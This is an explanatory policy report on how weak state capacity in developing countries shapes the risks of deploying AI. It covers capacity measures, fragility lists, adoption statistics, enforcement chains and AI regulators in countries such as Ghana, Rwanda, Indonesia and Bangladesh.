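# How weak state capacity changes the risks of deploying advanced AI

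## State capacity and the ways it enters AI risk

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer, enforce law, control its territory and otherwise carry out its decisions. Political scientists and economists use the idea to help explain economic growth, civil war and public health. It matters for AI because advanced systems now reach countries whose governments can do little to monitor how people use them, investigate harm or punish those who cause it.

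Some of that harm comes from deliberate misuse of an AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write thousands of convincing messages. Some comes from accidents, caused by an error in the system or by the way an institution fitted it into its work. A government with working police, courts and inspectors can do much more about both than a weak-capacity state, meaning a country where state capacity is low across most of the functions that matter for overseeing AI. Such a country may be poor, undemocratic or at war, but need not be any of these.

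### Kinds of capacity

Sociologists such as Charles Tilly first used "state capacity" to mean a state's power to raise revenue. The economists Besley and Persson widened the term in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development* (2009) to cover both fiscal and legal capacity. Fiscal capacity is the means to collect taxes, including competent auditors and systems to tax income at source or run a value-added tax. Legal capacity is the means to enforce contracts and support markets, including courts, trained judges, and registers of property and credit.

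Their model separates what a government decides from what it can carry out. The government chooses a tax rate *t* and a level of legal protection *p*, subject to *t* ≤ *τ* and *p* ≤ *π*, where *τ* is fiscal capacity and *π* is legal capacity. Raising either capacity costs money now and brings benefits later, when a rival may hold office, so a government that expects to lose power has less reason to invest. Similarly, a parliament can write any AI law it likes, but the state's legal capacity limits how much of that law takes effect.

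Fiscal and legal capacity also reinforce each other. Better courts raise incomes, so the same tax system brings in more, and a better tax system lets the government collect a larger share of that income. In the model, the gain from extra legal capacity, *π*, is *w*′(*π*) × {1 + *τ*[E(*λ*) − 1]}, where *w* is private income, *τ* is fiscal capacity, and E(*λ*) is the value the government expects to get from a unit of public money, compared with 1 for a unit left in private hands. When E(*λ*) is above 1, the gain rises with *τ*. When it is below 1, as can happen when factions often replace each other in power and share little, the government in the model invests nothing in tax collection, which is one reason weak states tend to stay weak.

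The political scientists Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), divide state capacity slightly differently, into extractive, coercive and administrative capacity. They derive these from the core jobs of a modern state (defence, internal order, basic administration and infrastructure, and revenue). Extractive capacity is close to what Besley and Persson call fiscal capacity. Coercive capacity is the force to keep order and make people comply. Administrative capacity covers skilled officials, technical competence, record keeping, monitoring and reach across the territory. Legal capacity involves both coercive and administrative capacity, since a court needs good records and someone to enforce its rulings. Overseeing AI depends mostly on administrative and legal capacity, with fiscal capacity to pay for them. Coercive capacity matters most when the person misusing the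 system is armed or in hiding.

### How researchers measure it

Nobody can observe state capacity directly, so Hanson and Sigman estimate it from 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, covering up to 163 countries in a given year. The indicators include tax revenue as a share of the economy, the regularity of the census, military spending, and expert ratings of the bureaucracy. One of the more informative indicators is the share of tax revenue that comes from duties on trade. Duties are easy to collect at a port, so heavy reliance on them suggests that a state cannot tax incomes.

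They then treat each indicator as a noisy reading of one hidden quantity:

*x* = *c* + *λy* + *ε*

Here *x* is the indicator, *y* is the country's capacity that year, *λ* is how strongly the indicator reflects capacity (a different quantity from the *λ* in Besley and Persson's model), *c* is a constant and *ε* is error. The model gives each country a single score for each year, from about −2.3 to 3.0. Hanson and Sigman also tried models with two and three hidden quantities, to see whether they could separate extractive, coercive and administrative capacity. Those models did not converge on stable estimates, and a traditional factor analysis did no better at separating the three kinds. Hanson and Sigman conclude that the kinds are distinct concepts but intertwined in practice. That seems right for national averages, though a model's failure to converge is weaker evidence than a test that directly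 shows the kinds moving together.

The World Bank's rating of a country's statistical system correlates most closely with the overall score, at 0.83, followed by the quality of the bureaucracy at 0.81. The number of soldiers per head correlates at only 0.26, and the number of police officers at 0.03. Hanson and Sigman suggest that rulers of weak or warring states hire more security personnel because they are weak. Whatever the reason, the number of police officers is a poor indicator of whether the police can investigate crimes.

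Hanson and Sigman also checked the capacity score against an experiment on ordinary competence. The economist Alberto Chong and colleagues had sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and timed how long the postal service took to send them back. About 60% of the letters came back, after 228 days on average. Hanson and Sigman found that, among countries with the same income, those scoring a point higher on capacity (roughly one standard deviation) sent back about 21 percentage points more of their letters, and did so 69 days sooner. Postal service is very different from AI, but the experiment measured how long states took to correct a small error in a public system.

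The dataset's main drawback is that it stops at 2015. The *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* entry in the catalogue of QoG, a Swedish research programme, lists December 2020 as the dataset's last update. The dataset is good for understanding what state capacity is but poor for identifying which countries lack it today.

### Fragility lists

Most people turn to the World Bank for current names of weak states. Until June 2026 the Bank kept a single list of "fragile and conflict-affected situations", its label for countries with very weak institutions or active armed conflict. The last edition, the *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, has 38 entries: 21 for conflict, including Ukraine, Nigeria and Myanmar, and 17 for institutional and social fragility, including Zimbabwe, Venezuela and several small Pacific states.

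In July 2026 the World Bank dropped both the label and the single list. Its *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026) describes the two lists it now uses, and a country can be on one, both or neither. The conflict list names 24 countries. A country qualifies when at least 20% of its people live in districts or provinces with elevated conflict deaths over the previous year. The Institutional Fragility List covers countries that score below 3.0 on the Bank's own 1-to-6 rating of policies and institutions. This second list is closer to a measure of state capacity, but it includes only countries eligible for the Bank's concessional lending arm, which serves mainly poorer countries, so it can leave out a richer country with weak institutions.

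The Bank had practical reasons for the split. Its strategy for 2026 to 2030 criticised the old list as backward-looking and the list's institutional rating as a poor proxy for fragility (World Bank, 2026). Some countries with fairly good ratings had deteriorated sharply, while many with low ratings, particularly small island states, had governance problems that might never lead to violence. The strategy also keeps countries whose main trouble is organised criminal violence off the public conflict list because, it says, the Bank lacks expertise in law enforcement. The list is therefore an incomplete guide to where criminals might abuse AI.

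The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, casts a wider net. It defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little resilience to manage, absorb or mitigate it, and it scores countries and territories on 56 indicators across economic, environmental, political, security, societal and human dimensions. The OECD's *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) puts 61 of them in high or extreme fragility. They hold 2.1 billion people, a quarter of the world's population, and 72% of its extreme poor. Of the 61, 24 are in armed conflict and 8 are at war. (That the World Bank's conflict list also has 24 names is a coincidence of two different methods.)

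The OECD framework's figure of 61 is not a count of weak-capacity states, because a drought-prone economy scores worse whether or not its ministries work. Older guesses are similar, though. Besley and Persson's *Pillars of Prosperity* lectures (2010) described a weak state as one that cannot support basic economic functions, raise substantial revenue, deliver basic services or keep law and order. They put perhaps 20 to 30 states in the failed or seriously weak group and about as many again in a merely weak one. None of these counts measures the ability to oversee AI. More countries probably lack that ability, since a state can pass all these tests and still employ nobody who knows how to examine software.

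### Income, regime type and conflict

Hanson and Sigman's state capacity score has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income per head, so income accounts for roughly three-fifths of the variation in capacity. Micronesia, for example, was on the World Bank's fragility list for the 2026 fiscal year because of its institutions, yet it moved up to the upper-middle income group in July 2026, according to the Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Income figures also depend partly on capacity. Jordan moved up in the same update largely because its statisticians had revised the national accounts and found the economy nearly 10% larger than they had thought.

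State capacity is even more distinct from regime type. Hanson and Sigman follow the sociologist Michael Mann, who distinguished a state's power to carry out decisions throughout its territory from its rulers' freedom to act without consulting anyone. They measure only the first, and by that measure Singapore was among the 25 most capable states in 2015. Capacity is also different from the wish to regulate. A government that has looked at AI and chosen light rules may be making a mistake, but that choice doesn't make it weak. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has described the United States as a state that takes on a limited range of tasks and is very strong within that range.

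Hanson and Sigman found particularly low correlations between state capacity and conflict. The World Bank's old list of fragile and conflict-affected situations included Ukraine because of a war, but also Tuvalu, which had no war.

Even so, poverty, weak state capacity and conflict tend to occur together. In *The causes and consequences of development clusters* (2014), Besley and Persson attribute the overlap between income, state capability and peace to common causes and two-way feedback. They and a colleague later used an algorithm to sort 67 countries on such data for 1990, 2000 and 2016. It found three groups, and almost no country changed group over those years (VoxEU, 2021). Nearly two-thirds of low-income countries were fragile or in conflict by the World Bank's old definition (*Fragility, Conflict and Violence* page), and nearly three-quarters of the economies on the Bank's list of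 fragile and conflict-affected situations had been there for over a decade (*Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations* report). Poverty is therefore a reasonable first indicator of weak capacity, and a country that is weak now will probably still be weak when the next few generations of AI models arrive.

### Uneven capacity inside one country

A national score hides differences in capacity between a state's agencies and regions. Hanson and Sigman point to research on this variation, including work on Brazil that pictures its capable agencies as an archipelago. The OECD likewise notes that the southern Philippine region of Mindanao is a pocket of poverty and local violence, although the country as a whole is outside its high-fragility group.

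Governments can create the same unevenness on purpose. The VoxEU column describes China as a state that works to provide good health care and education but finds it inconvenient to build the legal capacity that would constrain the ruling party.

A country can have a capable army or a well-run central bank but no working data regulator to enforce rules on personal information. Armies and central banks are old institutions that rulers have urgent reasons to keep in order. A data regulator is usually new, needs scarce specialists, and may annoy the ministries it inspects. For AI risk, the capacity of the agency that would have to notice a problem and act on it matters more than the state's average capacity.

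### Who can act on an AI system

The state is only one of the parties that can prevent harm. Another is the developer, the organisation that builds an AI model. A third is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on the public or in its own work. If a health ministry offers citizens a symptom checker that runs on a foreign company's model, the company is the developer and the ministry is the deployer. Governments are increasingly deployers themselves, and the World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, based on a survey of 60 economies, warns that officials' access to AI is outpacing formal guidance.

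Safeguards are the developer's measures against harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, checking who holds an account, and monitoring for abuse. A developer can apply them from its own servers, however weak the local police are. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy or switch it off, so most of the remaining protection has to come from the deployer or the state.

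### A simple account of risk

A rough formula helps to keep the different effects of weak capacity apart:

expected harm = uses × harmful events per use × damage per event

The number of uses reflects part of a country's exposure, which is how many people and institutions use an AI system or are subject to it, and how much depends on it. Harmful events per use is the rate at which misuse or accidents cause harm. Damage per event depends on the stakes and grows with the time it takes someone to notice a fault and stop it. If a system wrongly cuts off a pension, the family loses a month's money if a clerk catches the mistake in a month, and a year's money if it takes a year. A fault in the system itself also harms more people the longer it goes uncorrected.

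In an invented example, two countries each use an AI system 10,000 times a day, and a fault in it causes 1 harm per 1,000 uses, or 10 harms a day in each country. The country that catches the fault after 7 days suffers 70 harms, and the one that takes 300 days suffers 3,000. If the slower country used the system only 1,000 times a day, it would still suffer 300 harms, more than four times as many as the faster one. To keep the total to 70, it would have to use the system about 233 times a day, or 2.3% as much as the faster country.

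The example assumes that the fault has occurred, that the error rate is constant and that all harms count equally. Multiplying the result by the chance that the fault arises gives an expected value. For misuse, the delay is the time until someone closes the account, blocks the scheme or makes an arrest.

Weak state capacity can push the terms in opposite directions. There may be fewer uses, because a government that cannot keep digital records will struggle to build AI into its tax office or welfare system. The rate of harm may be higher if offenders expect no punishment, or if the system has to process languages and records its developer never tested it on. Damage may be smaller where little depends on the system yet, but larger where nobody checks it and citizens cannot appeal. AI may also change state capacity, for instance by helping a few inspectors review far more files, which would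 shorten the delay.

Counting reported AI failures will not show how these effects add up. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures where state capacity and digitalisation were higher, after allowing for the growth of each country's AI sector. Niu's explanation is that competent administrations absorb failures internally, so the public never hears of them, but the paper presents its analysis as a plausibility check rather than proof. A weak state could also have few recorded failures, but because nobody was looking for them.

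## How quickly AI spreads to weak-capacity states, and in what form

AI failures may go unrecorded, but companies and survey researchers count users, so the number of uses is the easiest part of the risk to estimate. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the steam engine spread to lower-income countries about 80 years after high-income countries adopted it. The lag was about 40 years for electricity and about 20 for computers and the internet.

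They also timed how long the internet and ChatGPT each took to reach 3% of the population. The internet took 6 years in high-income countries and 12 years elsewhere. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022, took 1 month and 6 months, so the lag was five months rather than six years. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much faster AI spreads, because it sets an app against infrastructure. Electricity needed a grid, whereas a chatbot runs on phones and connections that people had already paid for.

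Middle-income countries adopted ChatGPT especially fast. At launch, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months half came from middle-income countries. In mid-2025 their share was still above 40%, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). These countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, so even half of the traffic is less than their share of the population.

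The five-month lag doesn't describe low-income countries, though. It treats every country below the high-income line as one group, and most of those countries are middle-income. The World Bank also estimated ChatGPT use separately for each income group, as of April 2025:

| Country income group | Share of internet users who used ChatGPT | Times lower than in high-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% | – |
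| Upper-middle | 5.8% | 4 |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% | 5 |
| Low | 0.7% | 36 |

More than two years after the launch, 0.7% would be far short of the 3% mark even if everyone in low-income countries had been online. The estimates come from website traffic. They miss many users in China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure. They can also count one person with several devices more than once, which probably inflates the high-income figure most. Neither problem is likely to explain a 36-fold gap.

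The table doesn't separate out conflict-affected countries. The low-income row is the nearest substitute, since most low-income countries were fragile or in conflict by the World Bank's old definition. But it leaves out middle-income countries such as Nigeria and Ukraine, which were both on the Bank's last list of fragile and conflict-affected situations and where AI use may be much higher.

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI (products that produce text, images or other content) in each quarter. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the first-quarter share at 27.5% in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South. The shares rose to 28.8% and 16.2% in the second quarter, according to a Chinese news item, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

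Microsoft estimates AI use by adjusting usage data from its own software for the devices people use, internet access and population. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang, McCullers and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and notes that it may slightly overestimate use. The method treats AI use on computers and on phones as unrelated, when the same people probably tend to do both. The estimates are probably least reliable where few people own a computer.

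The Global South is also too broad a category to stand in for weak-capacity states. South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, had reached 23.1% by the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online. In most Sub-Saharan African countries the share is below 10%, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page. The page also cites Anthropic's data on its chatbot Claude, in which the poorest countries' usage scores are about a tenth of those in high-income countries.

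Language also limits AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos even after accounting for income and internet access. Use can still grow quickly, as in Laos, where the share of people using AI rose by 31% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft attributes much of Asia's recent growth to better support for local languages.

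### Late or light

Low AI use today could mean that a country started late and will catch up, or that it will keep using AI less than others. In a 2018 study of how technologies spread over the past two centuries, the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the lag before a technology reaches poor countries has shrunk, but the gap in how intensively countries use it has grown. They attribute the widening of world income gaps in the twentieth century largely to this gap in use.

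A simplified version of the idea is:

use at time *t* = *m* × *F*(*t* − *d*)

Here *F* is the path of use in the leading countries, *d* is a country's delay, and *m* is how intensively it uses the technology compared with the leaders. With a long delay and *m* = 1, a country eventually uses the technology as intensively as the leaders do. With almost no delay and *m* = 0.1, it gets the technology almost at once but never uses it more than a tenth as much as they do.

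One year's figure isn't enough to distinguish these, but a series helps a little. In Microsoft's data, the gap between North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 points in the second quarter of 2026, while use in the South went from 57% to 56% of use in the North. A constant *m* with little delay would produce a steady ratio like that, but so would a pure delay if use were growing exponentially. The series also covers only a year, so it is only a hint that AI is following the older pattern, in which a technology arrives early but its use stays light.

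In weak-capacity states, *d* determines when a criminal or an armed group can first get a tool, while *m* has more to do with how often ordinary people run into its errors. A country where both are small faces the risk of misuse early but, for a while, less risk from errors.

### The firm surveys

The same distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in the World Bank's report. The first chapter describes AI adoption by firms in developing countries as matching that in the United States. In Kenya and Nigeria, the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from under 5% in 2022 to about 40% by 2025. The fourth chapter, however, describes developing countries as still lagging.

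Both findings come from one survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. For the first, the World Bank asked firms when they had started using any AI technology, so a firm that occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its warehouse.

The study also found that, on average, 20% of firms in the six developing countries had recently used a chatbot, against 34% in the United States. For AI agents (systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own) and automated workflows, the figures were 10% and 24%. The gap was widest among firms with 20 or more workers, where 14% used agents or automated workflows, compared with 42% of American firms that size. Firms in these countries therefore trail American firms in trying AI, and proportionally more in handing work over to it.

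Neither finding covers most of the economy in a weak-capacity state. The survey included only formal firms with at least five workers, and none of the six developing countries is low-income. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers work in businesses with fewer than 10 people, and more than half are self-employed.

Of the countries in the survey, Nigeria comes closest to being a weak, conflict-affected state. Among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21% were using AI in some form, mostly chatbots on phones. These firms may have little to check a chatbot's advice against, so even light use may not be safe.

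The mix of jobs explains only part of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. An internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, but jobs in high-income countries are only about three times as exposed to AI. The World Bank attributes the rest of the gap to firms and people in low-income countries being less ready to use AI productively. Firms that don't use AI mostly cite lack of knowledge and high costs.

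### How AI gets in

Most of the chatbot use in these figures involves no decision by the local government. A mobile phone company needs a licence, masts and local staff, so even a weak regulator knows whom to contact. A chatbot company in California or Hangzhou can offer a free version to anyone in Malawi with a smartphone without opening an office there. If something goes wrong, the Malawian police have nobody local to question and no assets to seize, and the user depends on the company's own safeguards. Few of the governments concerned have decided what to do about this. According to the World Bank, Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries that had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, compared with more than 80 countries worldwide.

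Many people in low-income countries own a basic phone rather than a smartphone, so charities and start-ups reach them by text message and voice call. In Ghana, a tutoring service called Rori teaches mathematics by text message over weak networks. In Kenya, researchers set up a WhatsApp chatbot to advise maize farmers, a job that government extension officers had done on occasional farm visits. Services like these have a deployer with some presence in the country, which at least gives people someone to complain to. But the benefits can be uneven. Another WhatsApp assistant in Kenya, for small business owners, helped only those whose businesses were already doing well, because they were better at choosing and applying its advice.

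Open-weight models spread differently, because local developers can download models such as Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek and adapt them, as SEA-LION's makers did for Southeast Asian languages. Smaller models can run offline on a phone or laptop, which suits places with poor networks. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, was better than agricultural extension officers at diagnosing diseased leaves. The drawback is that a model can run offline without leaving a record with its developer or anyone else besides the user.

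Governments in lower-income countries overwhelmingly use predictive AI, which learns from past data to estimate a quantity or sort cases. They use it mainly to support decisions, analyse maps and satellite images, and give early warning of disasters. Kenya's judiciary uses AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to more than 1,500 mediators. The people in those cases don't count as AI users in Microsoft's statistics, but the system affects them. Those statistics therefore understate exposure to AI wherever a government uses it on its citizens.

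Officials also use chatbots on their own initiative. The World Bank found that public administration has more tasks suited to generative AI than other sectors do, particularly in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and that government licences and guidelines are rare there. An official with a phone can paste a citizen's file into a free chatbot, or ask it to draft a refusal letter, without any contract or rule that would alert a supervisor. It is unclear how often this happens, but it could be the most common form of AI use in some governments that have officially adopted none.

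### Does low exposure protect?

There is a good case that weak-capacity states are safer from AI than their lack of oversight suggests, because little there depends on it yet. About 66% of people in the Global South use the internet, compared with 90% in the Global North. In rural Sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack a consistent internet connection, so a faulty AI tutor would not reach most pupils there. Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones.

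The way people use AI may also protect them. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, whereas an agent or automated workflow may act by itself. Firms in the surveyed developing countries use agents and automated workflows much less. Governments are in a similar position, since the World Bank found that management information systems are widespread at every income level but AI is not. If a clerk still works from a ledger, the government can pay pensions even when the software fails.

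Low use could greatly reduce harm. In the invented example from earlier, the country that took 300 days to catch a fault suffered no more harm than the one that took 7 if it used the system about 43 times less. The real gap in ChatGPT use between high-income and low-income countries is about 36-fold among internet users, and wider across the whole population. If the other terms were equal, low use would offset most or all of the effect of even a 300-day delay. Low exposure therefore probably keeps total harm from everyday chatbot errors down in the poorest countries. It also keeps the benefits out, which is the World Bank's main worry, and the protection lasts only while use stays this low.

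The argument is much weaker for misuse. In a country with 10 million internet users, 0.7% is still 70,000 people, and one capable attacker can do serious damage. The attacker can also be abroad, using AI to break into a ministry's ageing computers. The World Bank warns that old systems and poor incident detection leave countries open to such attacks. Fraud with a cloned voice only requires victims to have ordinary phones, which are common even where smartphones are not. An armed group may need only one member with a laptop and an open-weight model. The risk of these harms depends on whether the tool is available and how well the target can defend itself. Low national use could even increase the risk slightly, if people who have never tried AI are slower to suspect a fake voice.

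Harm from a faulty national system requires far more exposure to AI. A government could cut off 100,000 pensions by mistake only if it had a digital register of pensioners, software whose decisions took effect without a person checking them, and no easy way to return to paper. A state that can't keep a register therefore wouldn't make this mistake on that scale. Harm from bad chatbot advice requires an amount of exposure in between, since it grows roughly with the number of people who rely on the advice.

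A country where few people use chatbots can still have a nationwide AI failure. Chatbot use has been rising by about a percentage point a quarter, which gives a government some warning, but a single contract can put every pensioner in the country under the same AI system within months, including those who have never owned a phone.

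## Where enforcement breaks down between a law and a penalty

A government that uses one AI system for every pensioner needs a way to hold the supplier and its own ministry accountable for mistakes. A law does that only if someone can enforce it. The enforcement chain is the series of steps from a written rule to a paid penalty. The government gives an agency a mandate, then staff and a budget. The agency detects a breach, investigates it and imposes a sanction, and the state collects the money.

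The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated a penalty as a price that an offender pays only with some probability. For the last four steps of the chain, that gives:

expected penalty = fine × detection × investigation × sanction × collection

Each of the four terms after the fine is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have. The table applies the formula to two invented countries with the same law and $1 million fine.

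| | Detection | Investigation | Sanction | Collection | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger state | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | about $302,000 |
| Weaker state | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $12,000 |

The weaker state does at least a third as well as the stronger one at every step, but the shortfalls multiply, so its expected fine is 25 times smaller. A company that cared only about money and could gain $100,000 by breaking the rule would obey it in the stronger state and break it in the weaker one. Mandate and budget don't appear in the formula because they determine the other numbers. If no agency has the power to act, the expected penalty is zero.

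### Agencies on paper

Several governments have promised AI regulators that do not yet work. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former Bangladeshi civil servants, compared Ghana, Rwanda, Indonesia and Bangladesh. They judged in April 2026 that none of the four had the institutions its AI policy required. Ghana and Rwanda have taken steps since then.

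Ghana's government first launched an AI strategy in October 2023, but the cabinet approved it only in February 2026, and the president launched the current version that April. In the foreword to Ghana's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the communications minister promises an "independent, well-resourced" Responsible AI Authority. The government gave itself a year to establish it, until April 2027. In early November 2026, a bill to create an agency that would set ethics and safety rules for AI was still due before Parliament (Ghanamma, *Ghana's AI strategy left out the power sector*, 2026). Meanwhile, the government is relying on existing bodies, including its data protection and cybersecurity agencies (Ministry of Communications, *Ghana launches national AI strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth*, 2026). In July it also promised a ten-year delivery plan with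 annual milestones, to answer doubts about implementation (B&FT, *Nat'l AI Delivery Framework in the offing*, 2026). The government has not missed its current deadline, but it has gone three years without the body it first promised.

Rwanda approved its AI policy in April 2023. The policy assigned a Responsible AI Office inside the technology ministry to monitor how well the government carried it out, according to the OECD's policy database. A ministry official said in June 2024 that the ministry had set up an AI office (allAfrica), but Chowdhury and Das wrote almost two years later that the Responsible AI Office had yet to open. Perhaps the ministry had a small unit that never did the monitoring.

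Rwanda's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026, and iAfrica reports that it takes over the duties of the ministry's AI office. President Paul Kagame appointed three of the agency's senior officials on 27 October (allAfrica's *Rwanda*, 2026).

The remit of Rwanda's National AI Agency includes ethics and safety, but its main purpose is to spread AI. In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, the technology minister, Paula Ingabire, says she expects it to address slow implementation and shortages of data, computing power, talent and investment, but does not list oversight. Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, argues in *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (allAfrica, 2026) that it is unclear whether the agency can compel anyone to act, and that the principles in the 2023 policy are not binding. A company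 that deploys a robot in Rwanda has no enforceable duty specific to AI.

Indonesia has waited longest. Its government's 2020 AI strategy called for an AI ethics council, which still did not exist in April 2026. By then, Chowdhury and Das report, Indonesia had begun to introduce facial recognition for law enforcement without any legal framework for it. Bangladesh has had the least time, since its government released its policy only in early 2026. The policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk AI and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. It would be unfair to expect Bangladesh to have built all this within a few months, but there is doubt about whether it could ever staff it.

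### Copying the form of a regulator

*Building State Capability* (2017), by the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for an organisation adopting the outward form of a successful one without gaining its ability to do the job. The idea comes partly from biology, where some harmless snakes have evolved the colouring of venomous ones and predators leave them alone. Governments can benefit in a similar way, because lenders, investors and other governments can easily check whether a country has an AI policy and an ethics council, but not whether the council has ever stopped anything. A government can therefore get most of the reward just for having them.

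Germany's development agency GIZ and UNESCO, the UN's education and science body, worked on AI policy with the governments of Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh. Chowdhury and Das grant that this expertise is real, but doubt that these countries have the foundations to support the policies they have borrowed. They also point out that Google committed $2.1 million to the development of Nigeria's AI strategy, which drew on a Google report recommending that the government put cloud services first. Outside help can produce a good document quickly, but the helper may benefit from what it recommends, as Google could because it sells cloud services.

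Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe a related danger, premature load bearing, in which reformers give a new organisation more work than it can handle, and it fails. Seven new bodies in Bangladesh would run that risk. Officials who cannot complete real impact assessments may approve empty ones and could keep doing so after the staff shortage ends.

The diagnosis is easy to overuse, though. An agency with no staff can mean that a government is only pretending to regulate or that it is just getting started. Time helps to tell the two apart, and Indonesia has had six years, which counts against it. Rwanda's government at least had a reason for putting skills first. It held that a country needs people who understand AI before it can regulate it, and Mugisha estimates that skills made up about 70% of the substance of its policy. He approves of that order but thinks Rwanda now needs a law with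 enforcement powers.

A country may have legal authority over AI companies without having an AI agency. Data protection, consumer and competition authorities already have powers over many things that AI companies do, and Kenya and Nigeria used such powers in the cases described below. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, Kenya and Nigeria. It found that four in five of the bodies that govern general-purpose AI there got their mandates before anyone was regulating the technology. For a weak-capacity state, the condition of the existing data protection office probably matters more than when an AI authority opens.

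### Staff and budget

Regulators often lack the money to enforce the law. In a World Bank survey, 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that they had enough money to handle complaints, investigate, hire and train, compared with 15% in high-income countries. Regulators everywhere have a reason to say they need more money, so the level of complaint is weak evidence, but the gap between the groups is more informative. The gap may understate the problem, because the survey could not include countries that have no data protection authority.

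Rwanda expected its AI policy to cost $76.5 million over five years but had raised only $1.2 million, less than 2% of that, by 2023, according to Chowdhury and Das. More money has come since, and The New Times reports funding of 25 billion Rwandan francs, roughly $17 million, for the country's AI hub. But the hub's role is to help start AI projects, and its funding does not pay for anyone to inspect them.

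Governments can set up a regulator's office more easily than they can staff it with skilled people. The EU's AI Office has about 140 people, and member states have their own authorities. In Bangladesh, Chowdhury and Das expect the proposed data governance authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the technology ministry, most with no background in machine learning. Officials on loan may also be reluctant to rule against the ministry they will return to. Even in the United Kingdom, the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, found that regulators in fields from health to finance lacked AI knowledge and coordinated poorly.

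### Harm that nobody records

An agency with money still has to find out that something went wrong. The main public source on AI failures is the AI Incident Database, whose editors work largely from news reports. Schwab and colleagues note that it lists 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024. For an incident to be listed, the victim has to notice the harm and suspect that AI was involved, and a journalist has to hear of it and publish. It is more likely to be listed if the report is in a language the editors read.

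Each condition is harder to meet in a state with weak capacity. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) describes credit-scoring systems that shut informal workers out of borrowing. A street trader whose loan application fails may never learn that software made the decision. Orembo also describes cases, reported by a UN scientific panel, in which machine translation translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in languages that developers rarely test. A clinic without a second translator might blame the resulting illness on the patient's original disease.

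This can badly distort comparisons between countries. Suppose one country has 200 AI incidents a year and each of the four conditions holds 60% of the time, so about 26 incidents reach the database. Another country has 1,000 incidents, but each condition holds 20% of the time, so one or two reach it. The second country has five times as many incidents but about a sixteenth as many records.

Under-recording cannot be the only influence on incident counts, since Niu found fewer recorded failures in stronger states, not more. The counts are therefore hard to interpret, and a regulator that wants to know how much harm AI does in its own country has to investigate directly. Official reporting would help, but few governments have set it up. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed have fairly stable arrangements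 for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

### What happened when inspectors made more visits

A field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that sending out more inspectors may not do much by itself. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator on 960 industrial plants. They randomly chose half of the plants for extra inspections, enough to bring visits up to the legal minimum. They also assigned the extra visits at random, so officials could not choose where to go.

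In one experiment, plants in the treatment group got more than twice as many inspections as the others, and inspectors cited them for violations more than twice as often. But they complied with the pollution standards only slightly more, and their average emissions did not fall significantly. The regulator was also no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the legal limit, or to impose costly penalties.

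The explanation lay partly in how officials chose which plants to inspect. When they could choose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used the results to model the regulator's choices, and estimated that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Officials achieved this with poor information on how much each plant polluted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Officials also tended to save severe penalties for the worst cases, so an extra citation for a modest breach had little effect.

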